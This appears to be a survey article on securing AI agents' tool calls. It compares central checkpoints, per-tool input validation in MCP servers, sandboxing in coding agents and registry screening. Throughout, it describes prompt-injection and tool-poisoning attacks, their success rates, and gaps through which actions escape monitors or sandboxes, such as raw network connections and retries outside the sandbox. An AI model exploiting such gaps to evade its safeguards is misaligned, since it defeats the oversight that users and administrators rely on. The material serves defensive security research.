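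*Agenra* acknowledges that its monitor, however sound its core, cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. In a public contest that Uchibeke describes, attackers successfully manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group had no success in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. With a single checkpoint, a forgotten rule can therefore leave a gap just as a forgotten check in a tool would, unless the checkpoint refuses calls by default.

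An agent's actions can still bypass a checkpoint that was meant to be mandatory. FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action, and Palumbo and colleagues say that code opening a low-level network connection directly would escape it. Some attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo appeared in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that test. Uchibeke assumes that the framework calls the checkpoint correctly, and a developer has to connect AgentGuard to each agent. Developers can still forget to connect a checkpoint, but they have to do it only once per agent or route instead of once per tool.

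*Kairos* (2026) addresses uneven safeguards by putting the agent in an isolated environment and placing the monitor where data enters and leaves. The agent has no other channel, so the monitor's coverage does not depend on which tool or library the agent uses.

### What a central check knows about an argument

The argument a checkpoint inspects may not show what the tool will do with it. One tool might use the words "june report" as the name of a file to open, another as a folder to create and a third as a phrase to search for on the web. A rule about file access should apply to the first two but not the third. The framework's developers can work out how their own tools use an argument, but for a plugin or a remote MCP server they may have little more than the supplier's description.

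The call may also change after the checkpoint has approved it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studied ten agent harnesses, the software that carries a model's call through several stages to the program that runs it. All ten changed a call. The study concerns failed tasks, not attacks, but the same problem could make a checkpoint approve one action while the tool performs another. The paper's remedy is to deliver the call in a form that the stage that changed it cannot alter, or to refuse the call. Placing the checkpoint after the last stage that might rewrite the call would also help security.

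Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that the best time to decide whether to allow a tool call is just before it runs, when the system can still stop it and has the exact arguments, the user's request and the record of what the agent has read. PACE relies on a schema that describes the effects of each operation and its arguments. If the operation or any argument has no schema, PACE refuses the call rather than guess what an unfamiliar argument means.

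On eight full benchmarks, PACE reduced task success by at most about three percentage points compared with an undefended agent. In a smaller experiment on selected cases, success on one of the benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The version that Li and colleagues tested also relaxed some of the conditions behind their formal guarantees. They prepared schemas for the benchmark tools beforehand, and an organisation with hundreds of tools would have to do the same. Even a complete set of schemas would not reveal a second, undeclared request that a tool makes internally.

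A lower-level checkpoint avoids some of this work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before they take effect. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. AgentBouncer can block one harmful operation inside a tool and let the rest continue, regardless of what the tool's arguments appeared to mean. A fixed profile decides some requests, and a language model judges the others using the user's task and the tool call as context. AgentBouncer then reuses those decisions for the rest of the run, and can extend permission for one file to everything in a folder above it. This saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut. Like other local safeguards, AgentBouncer does not cover remote MCP servers.

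*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a framework that sends local tools, plugins and MCP tools through one permission layer, but it states that tools still need secure implementations. This seems right for arguments too, since someone who understands a tool has to explain what its arguments do. If nobody does, PACE's compulsory checkpoint would refuse to run the tool, whereas Flowise's scraper kept fetching pages without checking the deny list.

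## The case for making each tool enforce its own limits

For a central checkpoint to work, someone has to specify what each tool's arguments mean. The tool's author usually knows this best, so some researchers want the author to write the checks too.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) describes an MCP server with a tool that takes screenshots of web pages. The server checked only that the tool's argument was a properly formed URL, so a URL pointing to a file on the server's disk would make the tool return a picture of that file. The argument's declared type, a string, allowed this, and only the word "webpage" in its description indicated that local files were off limits. The tool's author could have enforced that limit by adding a rule that rejected local files.

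The framework may not check the arguments it passes to a tool. In tests of six frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, Ananto and colleagues got a tool to run with exactly the arguments an outsider had supplied. In the LangGraph test, the model wrote a refusal only after the tool had returned its result. They conclude that a tool should treat every argument as untrusted and check it independently.

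### What MCP asks of servers, clients and users

Similarly, under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, control access, limit how often clients call the tools and sanitise the outputs. Clients "SHOULD" show the user a tool's arguments before sending them and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Developers have to follow a "MUST" but may depart from a "SHOULD" if they have a good reason.

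The Model Context Protocol overview adds that hosts must obtain a user's explicit consent before any tool runs, and that users should understand a tool before authorising it. But "must" and "should" are in lower case here, and the overview gives these words formal force only when they are capitalised. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. The server therefore has the firmest duty to check arguments, but one that fails to do so can still connect to clients and answer their calls.

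Users are a weak second line of defence. In a March post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust. Even a user who reads a tool's arguments before approving them may not know what the tool will do with them.

The revision of 28 July 2026 gave servers more to check but left this division of duties largely unchanged. The November 2025 version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already called for explicit consent, and the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) includes none to the servers' four duties.

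Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a server link one client's calls in a session, but the new version has no sessions. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls. Anyone who obtained another customer's identifier might then reach that customer's basket. The protocol's security guidance therefore forbids servers to treat possession of an identifier as proof of identity, and recommends tying each one to an authenticated user. The server has a record of whose basket it is, whereas a central checkpoint would receive only the identifier string.

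The revision also deprecated Roots, a feature that let a client tell a server which folders to work in. The Model Context Protocol (2026) page on Roots recommends that servers check every path against those folders but does not require it. The Model Context Protocol proposal to retire the feature cites this vagueness and low adoption. Roots will keep working for at least a year, and the suggested replacements include server configuration and tool arguments. Configuration seems safer because an administrator sets the permitted folder. If the model supplies that folder as an argument, a prompt injection could change it along with the requested path.

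The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a change that helps central checkpoints instead. Each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the rest of the request. The name alone is not enough to determine whether a path is permitted, although a server's developer can have selected arguments copied into headers too.

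Developers get little detailed help with the general duty to validate inputs. The security guidance has a long section on SSRF that advises them to check every redirect, connect only to the address already looked up, and avoid writing address checks by hand. This advice covers mistakes that developers made in LangChain, AutoGPT and PraisonAI. But the section concerns the requests a client makes while logging in to a server, and it does not mention tools that fetch pages.

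### Testing tools against their own descriptions

Ananto and colleagues built ToFu, a fuzzer, to find tools that do not enforce their own limits. A fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs and watches for failures. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that opens a forbidden file usually returns the contents and reports success. ToFu therefore uses the tool's description to determine what should count as a failure.

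The program has 74 checks. Each combines a kind of argument, such as a file path, with hostile values to try, a rule the tool should follow and the evidence that would reveal a breach. Eleven checks always run, 35 run whenever relevant evidence appears, 27 run only if a language model selects them, and one is unused. The model reads each tool's name, description and schema and selects three checks on average. It also determines whether the tool should respond to a forbidden value with an error, return a harmless fallback such as an empty list, or accept the value, since some tools are meant to process any text. A second request to the model produces about 11 starting inputs.

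ToFu then varies those inputs for 60 seconds per tool while keeping them in the format the schema requires. In Python servers, 21 monitors inside the program record actions such as opening a file, so ToFu can compare the file a tool opened with the folder it should have stayed in. In JavaScript servers, which have no such monitors, ToFu mostly looks for tools that accept a value they should have refused. The language model does not judge the results. For the screenshot tool, which is in JavaScript, the model had already selected eight checks and specified that the tool should reject any address they flagged. The tool returned a picture instead, so ToFu recorded a bug.

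Ananto and colleagues narrowed a catalogue of 13,875 MCP records to 273 servers on which at least one tool call succeeded. They excluded duplicates, little-used projects and servers in other languages, and many of the remaining servers failed to build or needed a login. The final set lists 3,405 tools. ToFu flagged 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 on review and removed 152 duplicates, leaving 253 verified bugs in 343 tools on 118 servers.

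Many of these bugs are minor. In 115 cases a tool repeated part of its input without neutralising characters that another program might interpret, and in 58 an input could add false entries to a log. The harm depends on what later displays the output or reads the log. Another 79 bugs involved access to files, networks or commands, or data leaks. These affect at most 29% of the servers, and fewer if some servers have more than one.

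During the tests, flaws led one server to delete files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine and another to close terminal sessions it did not own.

The study also supports the view that a check has to fit the meaning of the argument it inspects. When the researchers removed the step in which the model matches checks to arguments, they found no possible path traversal bugs, down from about 100. When they ran all 74 checks on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. A central checkpoint that applied the same rules to every string would probably have similar problems.

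A central checkpoint could also read the published descriptions that ToFu used to interpret the arguments. But those descriptions depend on the same authors, and they omit some of what a check needs. For example, ToFu had to take the permitted folder from each server's configuration.

### How uneven the tools are

About 10% of the 3,405 tools had a verified bug, but 43% of the servers had at least one such tool. Affected servers had 2.9 flawed tools on average, while all servers in the study listed an average of 12.5 tools, so affected servers seem to have a few flawed tools among many sound ones.

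The averages can't establish that, partly because ToFu ran only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools in each full test. Dividing by 3,405 counts every untested tool as sound. The 343 flawed tools are about 23% of those that ran, and servers average 5.5 tested tools each. Some of those tools were barely tested, since 122 of the 123 that ToFu ran on one server failed at login.

A tool without a bug may also have needed no protection. A clock tool, for example, takes no path or address to mishandle. A proper measure of unevenness would count the tools on each server that accept a file path, then count how many of those check it. Ananto and colleagues do not give that breakdown.

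The researchers compare ten servers individually. On a WordPress server, 13 findings came from a single SSRF bug, and on a media-processing server, ten came from a single path traversal bug. The tools on each of these two servers probably shared faulty code, which gave them the same weakness. A server for searching research papers, however, had 20 findings from 19 separate bugs. The researchers chose the ten servers to illustrate disagreements between testing programs, so the sample does not show which pattern is more common.

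A rough calculation suggests that flaws cluster on particular servers. If every server had 12.5 tools and each tool had an independent 10% chance of a flaw, about 73% of servers would have at least one, but only 43% do. Shared code and differences in server size would explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that some server authors check inputs throughout and others hardly at all. An agent that loads tools from several servers would then have uneven safeguards even if each server were consistent.

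### Security in tool descriptions

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools on 100 MCP servers. About 65% of the tool descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. Another 28% added constraints, such as what input the tool needs, and 7% included a security restriction or warning. Argument descriptions had more constraints, but fewer than 2% covered security. A developer might enforce a limit in code without documenting it, but then neither a tester nor a checkpoint could find it in the description.

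The researchers also collected 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities, and the mix is very different from ToFu's. They found 35 by searching NVD for MCP servers in general and 18 on the 100 projects' own issue pages, so the total is not a rate for the 100 servers.

| Flaw | Verified bugs, Ananto and colleagues | Public reports, Shi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected output | 115 | 0 |
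| Path traversal | 64 | 9 |
| Log injection | 58 | 0 |
| SSRF | 7 | 3 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | 0 |
| Command injection | 3 | 27 |
| Other | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 253 | 53 |

People are more likely to report a flaw that could give an attacker control of a machine than one that garbles a log, which may explain why command injection makes up half of the public reports. ToFu counts minor flaws that people may never have reported. Neither column is a good measure of how common each flaw is across all MCP servers.

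Fixing a tool can take a lot of work. Shi and colleagues found that the average fix changed 204 lines of code across 5.5 functions, although a few large changes could have raised that average. Of 41 fixes, 19 replaced the risky code with a safer implementation and 17 cleaned up the input. Most of the others removed the feature. Four of the 41 left the flaw exploitable. Fixes took 37 days on average, and the flaws still unfixed when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92 days.

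A fix to Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages and documents to Markdown, was incomplete. Its web-page tool originally checked only that it was given an address. A contributor restricted the kinds of address it accepted and blocked private ones, but a user then pointed out that the new check was minimal and had inherited the weaknesses of an earlier project.

Because repairs are slow, Shi and colleagues tried to protect tools without changing their code. Their system, SpellSmith, adds a warning to a risky tool's description. The warning covers what the tool can do, which arguments might carry hostile input and which requests the model should refuse. They tested it on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts based on the reported vulnerabilities. With the original descriptions, 56.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6.7% with the new ones.

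A warning about the wrong kind of flaw worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 9.9%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model warier in general. Asking the model to reconsider each call lowered the rate more, to 2.2% without any warning and to 0.04% with an accurate one.

All the prompts were malicious, so these results don't measure how many legitimate requests a warier model would refuse. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. A warning could still protect users in the weeks before a repair, but it depends on a language model's judgement and does nothing when another program calls the server directly.

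### Thousands of independent authors

The main objection to leaving protection to each tool is that thousands of developers will not all do it well. The specification's instruction to validate inputs applies to all of them, but 118 of the 273 servers still had a verified bug. Some mistakes are also hard to anticipate. AutoGPT and Flowise both had developers working specifically on SSRF, yet the code in each project looked up an address twice and left the same gap. Someone who writes a small server in a weekend is unlikely to do better without help.

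Supporters reply that authors don't have to start from scratch. Many build servers with an official software development kit (SDK), a package that handles the protocol. The main MCP SDKs have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July announcement. Automated installations probably inflate that number, but a safe default in an SDK would still reach many new servers. A template could also include a file tool with a working path check for authors to copy.

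Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the Python SDK already warns authors who use Roots and recommends taking paths as ordinary arguments instead. The SDK could also warn authors when a tool accepts a path but declares no permitted folder. Authors would still have to choose the folder, and they could still open files without using the SDK's check, a weakness Flowise's wrapper shared.

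The official SDKs also undergo conformance tests, and the Ruby one passes all of them, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. But an SDK can follow the protocol while a tool built with it accepts a forbidden path. Catching that requires testing the tool itself, and ToFu's results suggest that this can be quick. ToFu found 231 of its 253 bugs within the 60 seconds it allowed each tool. With that limit, fuzzing a server with 12 tools would take 12 minutes, so an author could do it before every release.

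A clean result from ToFu would not prove a server safe. Three full runs each reported about 430 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it can miss a flaw that depends on an earlier call. A person then has to remove the false reports. A developer who left out an input check may not test for one either. A company that wants to use the server could run ToFu instead, provided it has the code, a login for any service the tools need, and a sandbox in case the server deletes files.

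## The case for protecting the riskiest tools most

Writing and testing checks for every tool takes time, and some checks get in users' way, so a third group would concentrate them on the tools that can do the most damage. Putting a shell and a calculator behind the same sandbox, review and approval prompt would waste effort on the calculator and probably leave less for the shell. On this view, uneven coverage is sound if somebody chose it, documented it and added other safeguards for the tools it leaves out.

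The makers of coding agents work roughly this way, but their documentation doesn't make a general argument for protecting tools unequally. OpenAI (2026) comes closest, in its account of how the company runs its coding agent, Codex. The company wants low-risk everyday actions to be "frictionless" and higher-risk ones to stop for review, and its rules treat some shell commands as safer than others. This principle applies to individual actions, and one tool can perform both low-risk and high-risk ones. The argument for extending it to whole tools rests mainly on cost.

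### What it costs to protect everything

The simplest way to cover every tool is to ask the user before each call. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

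If attention falls like that, every prompt about a harmless call slightly raises the chance that a dangerous call will get through. This is the best evidence for treating tools unequally. But the testers were not working on their own code, and people with something to lose might refuse more often. Anthropic also published the result to promote its own alternative to prompts. The decline is unsurprising, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings.

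A sandbox needs fewer prompts but more setup. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from inside it. Users can list such programs as exceptions, which then run with the user's full access. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe the same difficulty at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Even basic test and build commands often need unexpected privileges, so a naive sandbox would block them.

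### Claude Code's two layers

Claude Code has permission rules and a sandbox. Before a tool starts, Claude Code checks the permission rules to determine whether the call may run. These rules apply to the shell, the file tools, the web fetcher and MCP tools.

The sandbox limits what a shell command can do once it is running. According to Anthropic, the operating system enforces these limits on the command and on every process it starts. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its network traffic must pass through a proxy that checks each destination. The command can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user forbids it. The file tools, the web fetcher, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically) run outside the sandbox.

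A technical reason to treat the shell differently is that its commands are harder to check. A rule can compare a file tool's path with a list of forbidden folders, but it may be hard to tell from the text of a shell command what the command will do. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent, gives this reason for adding a sandbox. Banning a command by name does little to stop an attacker, who can run the same command in many other ways. Anthropic similarly says that its sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

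Anthropic's other reasons concern convenience. In May 2026, it listed three problems with asking about every command: users stop reading the prompts, interruptions slow them down, and the agent works less efficiently while it waits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but doesn't give the number of people counted or the period. At Cursor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to Betts and colleagues. The companies counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is more convenient. These reasons explain why the shell has a sandbox, but not why the file tools lack one. Anthropic says only that the file tools follow permission rules instead.

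Prompts can be uneven in the opposite direction. In the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode, a shell command can change a project file without approval, even when the file editor would need approval for the same change. The user accepts fewer prompts for the shell because the sandbox limits what shell commands can do.

The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting forbids that. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier reviews tool calls. The default protection is therefore broad but relies on a model's judgement, while the sandbox, which puts a firmer boundary around the shell, is optional. When Anthropic tested the classifier on the dangerous commands from the study,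 it did far better than the testers, blocking 937 of 1,053 and letting 116 through.

Users who want one boundary around everything can run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. The file tools, local MCP servers and hooks then face the same limits as the shell. Anthropic tells users to do this whenever they switch off permission prompts, and says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work, even when auto mode's classifier reviews the calls.

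A boundary around the whole process has to allow whatever any component needs, including write access to Claude Code's configuration files and a connection to the model's provider. It also can't give the shell less access than the file editor, though a user who wants that difference can run the shell sandbox inside the container. Neither boundary covers remote MCP servers or stops an agent with network access from leaking files it is allowed to read.

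### Copilot, Codex and Zed

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on code in a GitHub-hosted environment, behind a firewall that is on by default. According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, the commands that prepare the environment before the agent begins. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it is not a comprehensive security solution.

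GitHub gives no reason for the two exclusions. Excluding setup steps is fairly easy to defend, since a project's maintainers configure them and the steps often need to download software. Excluding MCP servers is harder to justify on grounds of risk because the model writes the arguments they receive.

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex also has a less restricted setup phase. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, but Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This is close to what supporters of unequal protection have in mind, because other safeguards make up for the limit that setup lacks.

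Codex turns its sandbox on by default on a user's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, it covers the agent's built-in file operations as well as the commands the agent starts, so Codex's file tools have a protection that Claude Code's lack. OpenAI's *Permissions* covers a newer system, still in beta, for setting limits on local commands. App connectors, MCP servers, and browser and computer control have separate controls. If a Mac cannot enforce the chosen limits, Codex does not run the command, whereas Claude Code by default would run it without a sandbox.

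Some of those separate controls are stronger than others. Codex's web search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to prompt injection from live pages. Codex always requires approval for MCP tools whose own annotations label them destructive. But a server's author could omit the label through carelessness or malice, so this rule is least dependable for the riskiest servers.

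Since version 1.14, Zed's agent has run its terminal and fetch tools in a sandbox by default. Unlike Claude Code, Zed applies the sandbox's list of permitted hosts to the fetch tool as well as the terminal. Zed's *Sandboxing* states that the agent's other tools run outside the sandbox but remain subject to permission rules. On Linux, Zed may run a command without the sandbox if the necessary software is unavailable, in which case it shows a warning.

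| | Claude Code | Copilot cloud agent | Codex | Zed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell commands | Permission rules; optional sandbox | Firewall | Sandbox and approval rules | Sandbox and permission rules |
| File tools | Permission rules | Not stated | Sandbox and approval rules | Permission rules |
| Web tools | Permission rules | Not stated | Separate search setting | Permitted hosts for the fetch tool; permission rules |
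| MCP servers | Permission rules for calls; local servers run outside the sandbox | Outside the firewall | Separate controls, including approval for tools labelled destructive | Outside the sandbox |
| Hooks or setup | Hooks run outside the sandbox | Setup steps run outside the firewall | Cloud setup has network access | Not stated |
| Documentation as of | 21 October 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 5 June to 2 July 2026 | 11 August 2026 |

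These descriptions can change within months. In May 2026, Anthropic's list of what the sandbox did not cover included only the built-in file tools and computer use (in which the agent controls the screen). By October, the list also included web tools, hooks, local MCP servers and several helper programs. The May page already stated that the sandbox applied only to Bash commands, so Anthropic may have improved its explanation more than it changed the software.

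MCP servers fall outside the main boundary in all four products, and they are not obviously low-risk. In Claude Code, a local server runs with the user's full access. One connected to a company's customer database could do more harm than a shell restricted to a single project folder. The vendors probably chose which tools to protect based more on ease of containment than on risk. An agent starts each shell command itself, and the operating system can restrict that command and everything it starts. The agent's maker can't know which files and services someone else's server will need. Protecting the riskiest tools first may still be a good policy, but these products are imperfect examples of it because their makers can't rank by risk the tools that each user will install.

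### When two tools reach the same file

Ranking tools by risk also works less well when a low-risk tool can reach the same data as a high-risk one. Suppose a user tries to protect a folder of payroll records by denying Claude Code's sandbox access to it. Shell commands can no longer read the folder, but the Read tool still can, according to Anthropic's documentation. Similarly, the sandbox's list of permitted websites does not limit the web fetcher.

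Defenders of unequal protection can reply that users should combine the layers. In Claude Code, a permission rule against reading the payroll folder applies to the Read tool and also to sandboxed commands, because the sandbox enforces permission rules that deny reading. A restriction in the sandbox's own settings applies only to the commands. A user who wants to protect the folder therefore needs a permission rule and the sandbox turned on.

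Even this is easy to get wrong, because a path that begins with a single slash starts from the top of the file system in the sandbox settings but from the project folder in the permission rules for reading and editing. Somebody who copied the payroll path from one to the other could end up protecting a folder that doesn't exist. A local MCP server could also open the payroll folder itself. A permission rule can block calls to that server's tools, but it doesn't control which files the server opens during an allowed call. Running the whole process in a container without the payroll folder would prevent the shell, the Read tool and the local server from opening it.

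Approvals can also spread between tools. If a user permanently allows a shell command to contact a new site, Claude Code saves the decision as a permission rule for the web fetcher, so the user has given both tools permission after being asked about only one.

A sandbox can also fail to contain the effects of a file written inside it. An agent may change part of a project that the developer later builds in an unsandboxed terminal. Claude Code and Codex protect some sensitive configuration files from sandboxed commands, and Zed stops those commands from altering Git's version-control records. But Zed calls the list of routes out of the sandbox "almost endless" and describes the sandbox as one layer among several. It advises developers to review the agent's changes before committing them, so they still have to do some of the work that a sandbox is supposed to save.

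### Whether users notice a documented limit

A vendor may choose and document a limit that many users never learn about. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, and are less sure about data use and other behind-the-scenes activity. The scope of a sandbox is easy to miss for the same reason, since an agent's summary of a file looks the same whether a sandboxed command or an unsandboxed file tool opened it.

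One Cursor user misread a safeguard in this way, reporting in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that their list of approved commands had no effect in sandbox mode. Cursor replied that the sandbox was meant to replace the list, and conceded that the interface was confusing. Cursor's *Terminal* describes the list as covering commands that can run automatically outside the sandbox, but the user had expected it to control commands inside the sandbox too. Another user understood the settings well enough to ask, in *Isolate MCP allowList from shell permissions*, for separate controls over MCP tools and the shell. These complaints show that some users have this problem, but not how many.

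Old settings can also weaken a new safeguard without the user realising. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, and a matching rule lets the retry run without asking the user. Someone who wrote such a rule months before turning on the sandbox would probably not expect this. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, and a stricter sandbox setting prevents the retry.

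Products can make their limits easier to see. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. But requests from MCP servers don't pass through the firewall, so they can't trigger this warning. A reviewer who doesn't know this might take the absence of a warning as evidence that the agent contacted nothing unusual. Anthropic provides short tests for checking that Claude Code's sandbox works, but they test shell commands and don't cover the file tools.

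A company administrator can use Claude Code's managed settings to require the shell sandbox for everyone and stop the program from starting without it, so individual developers don't have to notice when it is missing. Claude Code does not enforce the use of a container or virtual machine. A company that wants file tools and local MCP servers behind the same boundary as the shell has to use its own device-management software to stop developers from running the agent anywhere else.

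## The case for screening tools at the registry

The makers of coding agents can't predict which MCP servers each user will install, but a marketplace operator or a company administrator can examine those servers beforehand. Supporters of screening would put most of the effort into that review because few users can read a tool's source code, and even an expert couldn't review every tool an agent might load. Rejecting a tool at the registry also removes the need to sandbox it.

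Microsoft applies this argument to companies in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists*. MCP expands what an agent can access, so without restrictions a developer could connect an agent to tools that expose sensitive systems or allow unsafe actions. Microsoft's solution is an allowlist, a list of the MCP servers that a company's developers may use.

### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP marketplaces

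The concern predates the MCP marketplaces. In 2023, OpenAI let other companies offer plugins that connected ChatGPT to their services. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, drew up a taxonomy of possible attacks and checked OpenAI's plugins against it. They found many plugins that could carry out such attacks. They also called OpenAI's review process "frail", a judgement based on their own analysis and anecdotal evidence.

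OpenAI retired plugins in 2024 in favour of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services. In 2025 it introduced apps, which connect to ChatGPT through MCP servers. OpenAI could review every plugin because plugins worked only in its own product, but no single company controls the supply of MCP servers.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces. Fewer than half were valid projects, and the rest included placeholders, copies and abandoned prototypes. About 42% of projects appeared in more than one marketplace, but only 7% in four or more. If one marketplace rejects a server, users may still find it in another.

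### How common flaws are

Screening is worth the effort only if a fair number of the listed tools are unsafe. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two automatic scanners on the source code of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. A general-purpose scanner found flaws in 7.2% of them, most often exposed credentials. A scanner designed for MCP flagged 5.5% for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model.

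TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* covers 9,695 servers listed in four directories. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, matched the listings with results from an earlier AI-powered scan of the servers' code and reported security issues in 2,259 servers.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found 640 running servers on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and verified 68 flaws serious enough to report. Of the 414 servers, 380 did not use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password.

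*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry for suspicious patterns, then checked a sample of the findings by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Survey | Sample | Method | Unit counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Two automatic code scanners | Servers | 7.2% with general flaws; 5.5% flagged for tool poisoning |
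| TrendAI | 9,695 servers from four directories | AI scan of source code | Servers | 2,259 with issues (23%) |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the public internet | Live tests, with manual checks of serious findings | Flaws; servers without OAuth | 68 flaws; 91.8% of servers without OAuth |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the official registry | Pattern matching, with a hand-checked sample | Servers | 11.1% flagged for high-severity problems; about 7.6% after correction |

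Much of the difference comes from definitions. TrendAI's scan flagged 5,832 servers, 60% of the total. TrendAI then dropped the 3,573 whose only problem was a lack of authentication, which left 23%. Kraishan counted servers open to the network without authentication, and they make up most of the high-severity total. The similar figures from Hasan and colleagues (7.2%) and Kraishan (7.6%) therefore describe largely different problems.

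The two studies also use different units. Padilla counts 68 verified flaws, some of which may be in the same server, so at most 16% of the tested servers had a verified flaw. ToFu counts affected servers, and its much higher rate, 118 of 273, includes minor bugs such as false log entries.

Scanners also make different mistakes. Kraishan checked 42 of the scanner's findings in each of seven categories. The scanner was right 93% of the time about packages loaded without a fixed version, but only 17% of the time about command injection, because a pattern in the code can't show whether an outsider's text ever reaches the shell. The scanner found no tool poisoning on any of the 14,353 servers, though Kraishan acknowledges that it would miss disguised instructions. Hasan and colleagues report a rate of 5.5%, and the difference is probably due more to what each scanner counts as poisoning than to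 the servers themselves.

TrendAI's result needs the most caution. TrendAI describes the issues as confirmed, but in *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser explain how unreliable the underlying scan was. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities in about 19,000 code repositories, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The researchers picked 2,287 of these at random. A stricter agent kept 438, and manual review confirmed 93 as exploitable, or about 4% of the sample. If TrendAI's list has a similar error rate, most of the 2,259 servers may have no exploitable flaw.

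Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the 19,000 repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities. They calculated their central estimate, about 770, by multiplying the number of repositories by 4%, but the 4% is a share of the flagged vulnerabilities. Multiplying the 15,000 flagged vulnerabilities by 4% instead gives about 610 exploitable ones, probably in fewer than 610 repositories. The true number could still be higher, because nobody manually checked the flagged vulnerabilities that the stricter agent rejected.

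### What a missing OAuth login means

Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth. The paper at one point calls these servers "unauthenticated", but Padilla found that some require an API key or a fixed access token, so the figure is not the share that anyone can use. In one of the July scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use their tools with no credential.

Padilla's 91.8% is also probably higher than the share without OAuth among all public servers, because Padilla did not fully test servers that responded to the first connection with an authentication error. This would have excluded many of the servers with the strictest logins.

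Some servers, such as a public weather service, can reasonably operate without a login. But across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run shell commands. A marketplace could look for this combination without reading source code, by requesting each server's tool list and checking whether the server requires a credential.

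### Stars and verification badges

Marketplaces often show how many people have starred a project on GitHub, and some award verification badges. Stacklok, which maintains the curated registry ToolHive, classifies servers partly by whether they have a minimum number of stars and maintainers. Users who can't read the code may take such signals as evidence of safety.

TrendAI found that a server's stars, code changes and verified status are poor evidence of its security. It grouped servers by their number of stars and found little difference between the groups in the average number of security issues. Servers with many code changes did about as well as those with few, and verified servers averaged nearly as many issues as unverified ones.

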